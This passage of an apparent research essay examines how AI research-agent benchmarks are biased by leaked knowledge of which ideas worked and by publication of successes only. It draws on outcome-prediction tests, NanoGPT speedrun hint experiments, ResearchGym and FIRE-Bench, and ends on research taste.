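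Only 52 of these pairs come entirely from 2025. The best fine-tuned model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25. The interval for the better score is 44 to 70 percent, so this subset has the same weakness as the 33 unpublished pairs.

The most convincing evidence that the skill transfers comes from the test set of Wen and colleagues, who shared a version with 1,750 pairs. The best variant of Qwen3-8B scored 67.5 percent on it without further training. Mule and colleagues did not help build these pairs, and their training data contains none of the ideas. However, Wen and colleagues chose the June 2024 date to suit GPT-4.1, so Qwen3's pretraining may have included some of the papers published after that date.

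### Later tests with new experiments

Other researchers have tested models on experiments run by AI agents instead of published results, so that no paper contains the answer. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks from past machine learning competitions. They made 18,438 pairs from these programs and asked models which program in each pair scored higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.5 percent of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right on 50.8 percent.

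They also varied the information given to the models. With only the task and the code, accuracy was 56.7 percent. Adding a written report on the data raised it to 61.3 percent, but adding a report on unrelated data left it almost unchanged, at 56.8 percent. The models therefore relied partly on the details of the case, not just on general knowledge of which methods tend to win.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on pairs of programs from agents' earlier attempts at 40 unreleased tasks. The models picked the more promising program 65 to 67 percent of the time. This is not quite a prior-only baseline, because the models could also see how earlier programs had scored. When an agent could first run small experiments for five minutes, accuracy rose to 78.5 percent, a gain larger than the differences between the three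 models. With four hours, accuracy reached 84.0 percent.

More recent models do better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and test changes to working programs for eight past competitions. They asked five models to predict the new score from the program, the proposed change and its code. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted for 82 percent of 269 changes whether the score would rise or fall, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 76 percent. About 43 percent of the changes improved the score, so a model that always predicted a decline would have been right at most 57 percent of the time.

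The size of the effect was harder to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea the model ranked highest out of many would give about 70 percent of the gain from choosing the best one.

Models may still have some prior knowledge when the experiments are new, because the competitions are old and public. In one competition, the task is to predict whether a stranger will grant someone's online request for a free pizza. One proposed change was to use a column that records the giver's username if it is known. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a very large improvement. Its score would be the same whether it reasoned that a request with a known giver had probably succeeded or had read about the column in discussions of the competition.

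Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested predictions about changes to the training of small language models. Without records of past experiments, Claude Opus 5 ranked the changes much more accurately than chance. Across five training set-ups, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the true ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Giving it records from the four set-ups it wasn't being tested on raised the average to 0.73.

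In one case, similar changes to the optimizer had mostly improved training in four of the set-ups, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would also help in the fifth. But the fifth set-up already used Muon, and the variant increased prediction error by 0.036 bits per byte. Claude Opus 5, without seeing any of the records, predicted an increase of 0.035. A model told only that switching to Muon makes training faster would probably have made the same mistake as the statistical method.

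## How the choice of published successes biases rediscovery tasks

Rediscovery tasks usually include only ideas that worked, because their builders start from papers, and papers mostly report successes. A test that asks a model to choose between two ideas, by contrast, always includes one that did worse. Models also learn from a literature that over-represents success, and benchmark builders pick their targets from the most successful part of it. Both selection effects favour an agent that expects ideas to work.

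### How often ideas fail

The best evidence comes from projects that tested every idea and kept every result. In one, reported by Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 percent. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on a similar problem. They ran 74 experiments after an initial baseline run, and seven, or about 9 percent, brought an improvement.

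Success rates are much higher in other logs. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, in which agents try to improve the code behind papers with leading results. In the first two rounds, 70 percent of the changes helped. From the sixth round on, only 43 percent did, and the average gain from a helpful change had fallen from 3.6 to 0.3 percent. Ji and Ding count any improvement, however small, as a success, so chance may explain some of the later successes.

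The share of ideas that work depends on the starting point and on what counts as success. All these ideas also came from AI agents. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers scored research ideas before and after researchers carried them out, and the scores of AI-generated ideas fell much further than those of human ideas. Human researchers' ideas may therefore fail less often than those in the logs.

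Successes also differ greatly in size. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent test about 100 changes to an image-recognition network over ten weeks. One early change produced about 80 percent of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. An ordinary paper about the network would probably feature that change and leave out most of the others.

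### Why few failures reach print

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that use machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compare its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard numerical method. The researchers claimed that machine learning did better in 76 of the articles and worse in four. McGreivy and Hakim also took a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that mention positive or negative results, 220 mention only positive ones, and none mentions only negative ones.

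McGreivy and Hakim checked whether this is simply because machine learning nearly always outperforms standard methods. They looked at 60 articles about a technique that researchers already know to be slower than standard methods. Only 8 percent of the abstracts mention its relative speed or computing requirements, compared with 80 percent for the 76 articles that claim an advantage. They don't consider this proof of biased reporting, but they know of no other explanation.

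Selective reporting on this scale can make ideas seem to work far more often than they do. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas work and that researchers report 80 percent of the successes and 8 percent of the failures. Readers will see eight successes and about seven failures, and may conclude that roughly half of all ideas work. This is only an illustration, because the reporting rates come from a single field and apply only to abstracts.

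*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a more direct comparison from psychology. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96 percent reported a positive result, compared with 44 percent of 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers might choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

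Machine learning has few places to publish failures. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, mentions a NeurIPS workshop and an online journal that has seen little activity. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) point out that unreported failures would distort the field's record even if every paper were flawless.

Lee argues that language models inherit this bias and overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee presents no original data but proposes a test in which models predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials. Ho and colleagues found that models were optimistic when judging single proposals, which fits Lee's argument but could have other causes, such as training that makes models agreeable.

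### How benchmark builders choose their targets

To build FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues searched the 2024 and 2025 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. They treated acceptance there "as a proxy for research impact". A language model selected about 50 papers that mainly analyzed how language models behave, and two of the researchers reviewed them by hand and kept 30. The experiments had to use public data and models and run within a day on modest hardware, and the findings had to be non-trivial and supported by a figure or table. At least four of the 30 papers come from outside the three conferences, including one from a medical journal, so the researchers did not apply the conference rule strictly.

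*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used an even more selective process. The researchers began with 1,387 papers that four conferences had selected as highlights, spotlights or oral presentations in 2025. Automated filters removed surveys, analyses and theory, along with papers that lacked public code or data or needed too much computing power. The researchers chose five of the remaining 90 by hand. They removed each paper's new method from its code, kept the older methods as baselines and asked an agent to beat them.

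Such rules are reasonable, because a task builder needs targets that are correct and easy to check, and a prominent paper is a safer choice than an abandoned project. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each withheld method back into the code and confirmed that it came close to the published scores. This check is sensible, but it also guarantees that every task has a solution that works.

Choosing prominent papers probably also makes directional knowledge more common. Researchers discuss and build on prominent papers more than ordinary ones, so the training data of models trained after publication is more likely to include evidence that the method worked.

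### A benchmark that rewards endorsing everything

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 10 work, and publish only those 10. A benchmark builder turns the 10 papers into tasks and asks an agent whether each idea is worth pursuing. An agent that endorses every idea will score 100 percent on these tasks, but it would be right about only 10 of the original 100 ideas.

Measuring accuracy on the full pool isn't enough to fix this, because an agent that rejects everything would then score 90 percent. A better measure uses the hit rate, which is the share of working ideas that the agent endorses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of failing ideas that it endorses:

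score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

An agent that endorses everything gets 10/10 − 90/90 = 0.

| Agent | Working ideas endorsed | Failing ideas endorsed | Benchmark score | Accuracy on all 100 | Hit rate − false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
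| Judges fairly well | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |

The benchmark ranks the agent that endorses everything above the only agent with any judgment.

A builder can use this measure with only a random sample of the 90 failures. For the agent that judges fairly well, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±0.26 with all 90 failures and ±0.29 with a sample of 30. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten successes.

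The measure detects agents that endorse every idea, but it doesn't remove directional knowledge. An agent that has read the ten papers could get a perfect score of 1 by endorsing those ideas and rejecting every idea it doesn't recognise. Builders can prevent this by drawing the working and failing ideas from the same unpublished source.

Few rediscovery tasks require a yes-or-no answer, but they can reward optimism in other ways. ResearchGym gives no credit for concluding that the baselines cannot be beaten. An agent that never abandons an idea may therefore score well, although it would waste most of its budget on failures if it worked from the full pool of research ideas.

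### When the target is a finding

All the ResearchGym targets are successful methods. The FIRE-Bench targets are instead findings about how models behave, and several are about things that models do badly. For example, one finding is that language models cannot yet correct their own reasoning. An agent that expected every technique to succeed would get this finding wrong.

Here the bias is towards clear and surprising effects. If accuracy had not depended on where the relevant information sits in a long input, the result would probably have attracted less attention. It might also have failed Wang and colleagues' requirement that findings be non-trivial. An agent that always expects a strong pattern therefore has an advantage, even if it doesn't know what the pattern is.

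Two features of FIRE-Bench limit this advantage. The F1 score penalises wrong claims, so an agent cannot succeed by reporting every pattern it can think of. Some targets also include a partial null result, where an effect is absent in some cases. For example, one paper found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. To get full marks, an agent has to notice that it helps much less elsewhere. But only tasks in which the true answer is "no effect" would directly show how often agents report effects that don't exist.

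### What the existence of a task gives away

Tests of forecasting have a similar problem. Waiting for future events takes too long, so researchers often ask a model to predict events that have already happened, as if they had not. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how this can give away answers, which they call logical leakage. For example, if a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will discover alien life before 2040 and can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

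Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no from the date and the fact that the question already has an answer, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that this kind of inference reveals the answers to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10 percent in another.

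As with the speedrun tasks, an agent given a rediscovery task can infer that an improvement exists, because if everyone had failed, there would probably be no paper and no task. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked that no hint of the withheld method remained in the files, but an agent can still infer that such a method exists.

If an agent knows that a rediscovery task is based on a published success, it knows only that a working method exists. The leak is more serious if the task asks whether a particular technique helps, because the agent can then guess that the answer is yes.

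The wording of a question can also leak information if someone writes it after the event. Paleka and colleagues discuss forecasting questions that researchers generated from news reports. One was whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked unless a body had been found there. The researchers had added altered versions of such questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers still answered the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset with over 80 percent accuracy.

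FIRE-Bench has a milder form of this problem. When an agent is asked how accuracy depends on the position of information, it learns from the question that position is worth studying, an idea the original researchers had to come up with themselves.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked at the time of the test. For research tasks, this would mean choosing questions that the builder would have included regardless of the answer. That is feasible for a narrow question, such as whether a given change reduces error within a fixed budget. It is much harder for an open-ended search, because failed attempts can't prove that no solution exists.

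### Putting failures back into the test

Ji and Ding show one way to include failures. They used the AutoSOTA logs to make 296 pairs of changes. Both changes in a pair were made to the same version of a program, but only one had improved the result. They also had a language model write a rationale for each change without seeing the outcome, so that the wording could not reveal which change had worked. The models they tested answered consistently on some of the pairs and were right on 79.5 percent of those.

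Such pairs require a complete log. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's project recorded its reasons, the relevant literature and the exact change before each run, and added the result afterwards. When a change failed, the agent removed it from the code but left it in the log. A benchmark builder could choose targets at random from such a log. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, have released records of automated searches in which models proposed and tested hundreds of ideas for training language models.

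Even a complete log covers only the ideas somebody chose to try. Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent tended to make small, safe changes, mainly because it could keep a change only if the result improved immediately. A bold idea that needed several steps to improve the result would have had little chance.

Benchmark builders could also choose the targets before anyone knows the results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) proposed that reviewers judge deep learning papers without seeing the results and that the papers appear regardless of the outcome. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports for machine learning. A benchmark builder could similarly publish a list of questions, run the experiments and turn every question into a task. This costs more than reusing published papers because the builder has to pay for the experiments.

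Leech and colleagues consider evaluations easier to register in advance than model design, which is more chaotic. A builder can specify beforehand how to test a particular optimizer, but not which optimizer someone will invent.

Lee would go further and have researchers routinely publish their failures. That would weaken the first filter by giving models a more accurate picture of research, but a failure that a model has already read about is no longer a clean test of its judgment.

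### Failed ideas and failed implementations

One objection to using failures as targets is that a good idea may fail because it was implemented poorly. In experiments by Si and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for improving a model's mathematical reasoning, and 84 percent of them ran and produced a valid result. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, only 42 percent did. Ji and Ding count crashes, timeouts and invalid code as failures, so some of their failed changes may have been good ideas.

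Lee suggests sorting failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. A benchmark could then use only the sound negative results. This would help, but someone would still have to decide which experiments were sound, and Lee has not tested whether people can apply the categories consistently.

Wrong labels distort the measured score less when few ideas are good. Suppose again that a good idea fails in 70 percent of first implementations and a bad idea always fails. If 10 out of 100 ideas are good and each idea gets one try, three succeed and 97 fail. Only seven of those 97 failures, or about 7 percent, are good ideas. The measured score of the agent that judges fairly well drops only from 0.6 to about 0.56, but it becomes much less precise because there are just three successes.

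If 50 of the 100 ideas are good, 35 of them fail at the first attempt, along with all 50 bad ones. Good ideas then make up 41 percent of the apparent failures, and the same agent's score drops to about 0.35. The objection is much more serious for logs like those from AutoSOTA, where around half of the changes help, than for Karpathy's. Allowing up to five independent attempts at each idea would reduce the share of failure labels that are wrong from 41 to about 14 percent, but could cost several times as much.

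Published successes can be wrong too. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of the 76 articles claiming an advantage for machine learning compared it with a weak baseline. They repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger standard methods, which beat machine learning in seven of them. If a benchmark used one of those seven articles as a target, an agent that chose the stronger baseline would reach the opposite conclusion and lose marks for it.

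## What agents gain from being given the winning idea

Leakage accidentally gives a model the winning idea. Evaluators can estimate how much knowing the idea helps by running the same task with and without a deliberate hint. Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, because its public history shows which changes worked and when.

### The speedrun and Muon

Contestants in the speedrun all use the same eight graphics processors to train a language model that starts out with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The fastest training run to reach a loss of 3.28 holds the record. Loss measures how badly the model predicts web text that it was not trained on. Each new record builds on the code of the last. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the contest in April 2026 and counted 77 records since May 2024, which together cut the training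 time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Muon was the third record. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, and at every training step the optimizer adds an update to each matrix. These updates are usually uneven, with a strong effect in a few directions and almost none in the others. Muon makes the strengths, known as singular values, roughly equal, so that the network also learns from the weak directions. An exact calculation would be slow. Muon instead scales the update so that no strength exceeds 1, and then five times in a row replaces each strength x with

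3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

After five rounds, a strength of 0.5 becomes about 0.77 and a strength of 0.05 becomes about 0.76, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. An agent that has read only that Muon made training faster would have to work all of this out.

According to METR, developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A model trained today could therefore learn of Muon's success from many texts that never mention the speedrun.

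### Three kinds of hint

In each of the 19 tasks that Zhao and colleagues made from the speedrun, the agent tries to get from one record to the next. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers:

share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record took 5 minutes, the new one took 4 and the agent's version takes 4.6, the agent has recovered 40 percent.

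The researchers wrote three hints for every task: a step-by-step outline of the program (pseudocode), a prose description, and a short mock paper. They tested four models from early 2025, each with five strategies for searching possible programs. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 percent of the speed-up on average. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the five strategies when the agents had hints.

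| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Mock paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

The prose description is closest of these to directional knowledge, although it contains more detail. It helped none of the four models much. Pseudocode helped o3-mini much more, which suggests that o3-mini's main difficulty was writing the code, not choosing the idea.

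DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted the complicated changes described in the hint and produced faulty code. Without a hint, it often left the program unchanged and so avoided breaking it.

In another experiment, o3-mini built on its own code from one task to the next, with all three hints each time. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 percent of the second when it started from the human record instead, so flaws in its earlier code held it back even when it was given every idea.

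### A tool the models had not read about

Record 12 came from switching to FlexAttention, a programming interface for attention (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others). METR puts the speed-up at 30 percent and classes the contribution as shallow because the contestant mostly moved the code to an existing library.

The library came out in August 2024, possibly after the training data of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended. Zhao and colleagues say it is outside the models' knowledge and list records 12 to 14 as depending on it. On record 12, o3-mini recovered 10 percent of the speed-up and DeepSeek-R1 9 percent, averaged over all hints and search strategies.

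To test whether missing knowledge caused the poor results, the researchers added a blog post that explained FlexAttention with examples. The scores fell to 6 and 7 percent. A few pages of explanation may be a poor substitute for training on thousands of programs that use a library. If so, the effect of a hint can understate what a model gains from training data, which may provide practice with a method as well as the knowledge that it works.

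### Hints in ResearchGym

ResearchGym tests the search for an idea more directly, because its agents must beat existing methods without being given the published one. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each of five tasks. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, on a task about explaining predictions from time series. That run was about 31 percent above the baseline on one measure and 8 percent below it on another, for an average gain of 11.5 percent.

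They then gave the agent a brief description of the withheld idea, without code or settings. The table gives each score as a percentage of the published method's score. The averages in the last row count a missing result as zero.

| Task | No hint, average of three runs | No hint, best run | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 40% | 94% | 89% |
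| Splitting materials science texts into units | 17% | 49% | 83% |
| Matching images with text | 63% | 96% | 93% |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 64% | 107% | No valid result |
| Learning from generated experience | 14% | 34% | 2% |
| Average | 39% | 76% | 53% |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out the idea is a bigger obstacle than finding it. Their clearest case is the last of the five tasks, where the hint described a model that generates artificial experience for another model to learn from. The agent restated the plan correctly, but its generator never produced any data. On the first task, the agent implemented the published method faithfully and still scored below the baselines it started with.

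In their results, the idea may have mattered too. The average score rose from 39 to 53 percent with the hint, and the share of sub-tasks the agent completed rose from 26.5 to 56.2 percent. On the materials science texts, the hinted run did far better than any unhinted run. But Garikaparthi and colleagues report only one hinted score per task, and the unhinted runs varied so much that chance could explain either a large difference or none.

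A stronger agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.2, gained at least as much without the hint, averaging 62 percent. It had twice the time and money, but this probably doesn't explain its lead, because the GPT-5 agent's best runs did not improve when the researchers gave them another 12 hours and 10 dollars.

The agents' ideas also show that prior knowledge can mislead them. In more than 20 runs on the first task, every proposed method used two well-known techniques: adding small trainable parts to the network and penalising changes to important weights. The published method instead separated the size of each change from its direction. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that the baselines in the starting code often influenced such choices, so the agents may have been copying the baselines as well as relying on what they had read.

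### Where the speedrun's ideas came from

In its review, METR says that ideas for the speedrun can reach a model's training data directly, from the contest's public code, or indirectly, from published research. Starting an agent from the latest record reduces direct leakage because no later code exists yet. Indirect leakage is harder to rule out, since the idea behind the next record may have been published years ago.

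METR's reviewer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help go through the records and classify the ideas. An idea was imported if a contestant applied an existing technique directly, adapted if the contestant changed the technique significantly, and invented if it originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speed-up of 31 times. On a logarithmic scale, where the shares can be added, invented ideas account for only about 14 percent of the progress.

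An agent could therefore match most of the human progress without inventing anything, if it knew which published techniques to use. Knowing about the techniques is not unfair in itself, since the contestants also read papers. But the contestants had to find out which techniques would work in the speedrun, while a model trained later may have read the results.

The boundaries between the categories are blurry. One record that METR counts as invented combined a 2017 technique with ideas from the AI company DeepSeek. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. So an agent that starts from an early record has more to gain from knowing the literature than one that starts from a late record.

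Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rates the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look similar and four cases are too few. People outside the teams also don't know how much the humans steered the agents or how many attempts failed. One of the agents, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. No published paper could have pointed to that bug, so finding it is better evidence of original work than speeding up a known technique.

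### What the idea saved human contestants

The time people spend on a record gives another estimate of an idea's value. In a later study of what agents achieve for a given cost, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. One record took about 25 hours, with about 20 spent finding the idea and three to five tuning it. For another, the contestant tried around 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. Someone who already knew these ideas could have skipped most of the work.

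Yet ideas from papers took no less time per point of improvement. The three of the six records that drew on outside research took 61 hours for a combined improvement of 3.6 percent, or about 17 hours per percentage point. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2 percent, or about 13 hours per point. One idea from a paper needed almost no reading but two days of tuning, most of it unsuccessful. The paper had shown that the idea worked elsewhere, but the contestant still had to find the settings that made it work in the speedrun.

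METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record. By this estimate, an invented idea took about eight times as much effort per percentage point as an imported one. But METR told the model that invented techniques need more exploration, so the result partly reflects that assumption. Most of the imported ideas also came early, when large improvements were still easy to find. The interviews cover few records but are more direct evidence.

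### Agents that know the later records

METR tried starting agents from record 12, set in November 2024. It then asked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 about recent records, and both could name specific later ones. During its run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from the speedrun. It added value embeddings, the idea behind record 14, and chose a change from record 19 because it was a "known big speedup". GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to three later records without mentioning where they came from, so METR could not tell whether it had remembered them or worked them out.

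METR decided not to use these runs as evidence and started again from record 78, set in March 2026. None of the models showed any knowledge of later records when asked. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on the model and computing time over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, comparable to one or two human contributions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up in repeated tests.

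These gains are small, but they don't show how much leaked knowledge helped the earlier runs. METR gives no speed-up figure for the runs from record 12, and the code at record 78 was much harder to improve. The models may also have known useful ideas from the wider literature, and asking them about later records would not reveal this.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) offers a closer comparison. The company's agents depended on human records to keep improving. They competed in a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Agents that could read other contestants' public proposals reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. When the rules required every idea to be new, the same agents could not improve on the baseline.

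The Claude agent found one of the main ingredients of its best recipe, a variant called Contra-Muon, only because a restart led it to fetch the latest proposals, which in effect gave it a hint. The comparison still exaggerates the value of knowing what works, because banning known ideas is harsher than not knowing which of them succeed. Most human records would fail the same novelty rule.

More recent agents do much better without such access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models on the same version of the contest with no internet connection. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. They started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. Two runs of the same model typically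 differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8 percent of the gap, so small differences between models mean little.

Prime Intellect found that almost all the models arrived at the same winning ideas, which were similar to published ones. The models differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models rejected ideas after a single run or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own programming errors. Stronger models reran tests that had borderline results and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

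If every model already knows which ideas are promising, their ranking mostly reflects how well they experiment. But that knowledge may also raise their scores. Claude Fable 5 might have closed much less of the gap if it had never read about similar optimizers. That reading could also have made it more persistent, because an agent has more reason to retest an idea it expects to work.

Results also depend heavily on the contest. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the AI company Intology, coding agents recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress humans had made. They used most of their computing power to adjust settings and seldom tried new algorithms.

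### Why a hint gives only a rough estimate

Whether it helps to know the idea depends on what the agent can do with it. Suppose an agent picks the right idea with probability c and can make a given idea work with probability e. Its chance of success is c × e. A hint that reveals the idea raises c to 1, so the gain is

gain from the hint = (1 − c) × e

If an agent would pick the right idea 20 percent of the time but can implement only 10 percent of ideas, telling it the right idea raises its success rate from 2 to 10 percent. If it can implement 90 percent of ideas, the rate rises from 18 to 90 percent. Today's agents are much better programmers than those of 2025, so the small gains from hints in 2025 are weak evidence of how much hints would help agents now.

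But a hint experiment measures the value of the hint to a model that may already know part of the answer. Suppose leaked knowledge has raised the better programmer's chance of picking the right idea from 20 to 90 percent. Its success rate without a hint then rises by 63 points, from 18 to 81 percent, and a hint adds only 9 more. An evaluator who sees only that small gain might conclude that knowing the idea hardly matters. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen some of the records during training, so their scores without hints may also reflect leaked knowledge.

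A hint can also help an agent more than a leak in its training data. A model may never think of an idea it has read about while working on the task, whereas a hint puts the idea in the prompt and implies that the evaluator vouches for it. The agent then does not have to recall the idea, recognise that it applies or choose it over others. Opus 4.7 recalled the later records unprompted, but nobody knows how many useful ideas it had read about and did not recall.

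Evaluators can reduce the first of these problems by starting with a model that lacks the idea, for instance after unlearning, and giving it hints that become more detailed one level at a time. The hints would still direct the model's attention in a way that ordinary background knowledge does not.

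## Research taste as a summary of past results

A hint supplies one idea for one task, but a model that has read thousands of papers has some sense of what tends to work in almost any project. Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, seems to depend on this background knowledge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from the ability to implement ideas.

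Research taste may be largely a summary of experience with which ideas worked. If so, directional knowledge is part of taste, and a test that removed all of it would also remove some of the skill it was meant to measure.

### Memory, regularities and reasoning

Suppose a model must predict which of two changes will make a language model train faster. It might recall from its training data that the first change set a speedrun record. It might apply a rule drawn from many outcomes, such as that new optimizers tend to help more than further tuning of old ones. Or it might reason that the second change can't save more than 2 percent of the training time, because it speeds up a step that takes only 2 percent.

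Memory does not help with questions whose answers appeared after the model's training data ends. Regularities in past results still help if new questions resemble old ones, but they can do worse than guessing when conditions change. In the experiments on AI research world models, a rule drawn from four training set-ups failed in the fifth because that one already used Muon. Reasoning depends less on how familiar the question is, but it requires the relevant facts, and some of these can be learned only by running the experiment.

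A single score can't show which of these a model relies on. If a model remembers a share m of the outcomes and is right about a share a of the rest, then

score = m + (1 − m) × a

The three models below all score 80 percent on old questions. The last column assumes that new questions are no harder and that the model's rules still hold.

| Model | Outcomes remembered | Accuracy on the rest | Score on old questions | Score on new questions |
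|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly memory | 60% | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 50% |
| Some memory | 20% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| No memory | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Directional knowledge, meaning knowledge of which method did better, falls between remembering a specific result and knowing a general pattern. "Muon made training faster" is the outcome of one comparison, but it is also a rough guide to similar comparisons. The more cases such a rule covers, the more it looks like taste rather than a leaked answer.

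### The case for learned regularities

Information theory gives "compressed" an exact meaning. Suppose a researcher has seen the results of 1,000 comparisons between two ideas, and either idea was equally likely to win each time. Writing down all the winners takes 1,000 bits. A rule that predicts 80 percent of the winners leaves an uncertainty of

−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

per comparison, or about 722 bits in total. The rule therefore compresses the record if it takes less than 278 bits to state. A list of the winners saves no space and doesn't help with comparison 1,001. A short rule does help, provided the next comparison resembles the earlier ones.

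People seem to acquire taste in much the same way, and nobody expects a senior researcher to work out from first principles why a project looks unpromising. A rule learned from old cases seems good enough if it gives good answers in new ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight unreleased machine learning tasks and found that they worked largely by combining what they knew. The experts chose the experiments and a coding agent ran them. Of the solutions they submitted, 72 percent combined published components, 20 percent followed an existing recipe and 8 percent changed the structure of a component. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature.

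Fresh reasoning may be a poor substitute for experience. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected 502 points in agents' software and machine learning projects at which two directions were possible and one turned out better. They showed 14 models each project up to that point and asked them to choose a direction. Random guessing would score 25 percent under the same both-orders rule as in the tests on pairs of published ideas. The models averaged 62.3 percent when the project so far already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0 percent when the deciding evidence came only from substantial later work.

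Giving two of the models more time to reason changed their scores by −0.2 and +2.2 points. That makes sense if the missing facts lay in the future, since reasoning could not supply them. Experience of similar projects might have, but these models had presumably read about many projects and still did no better than guessing. The result therefore suggests that neither extra reasoning nor patterns learned from past projects helped much.

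More reasoning may be useful when a model can also run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and the computing power it needed to reach a given score then fell by a factor of about 1.38. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no effect.

### How taste loses its value

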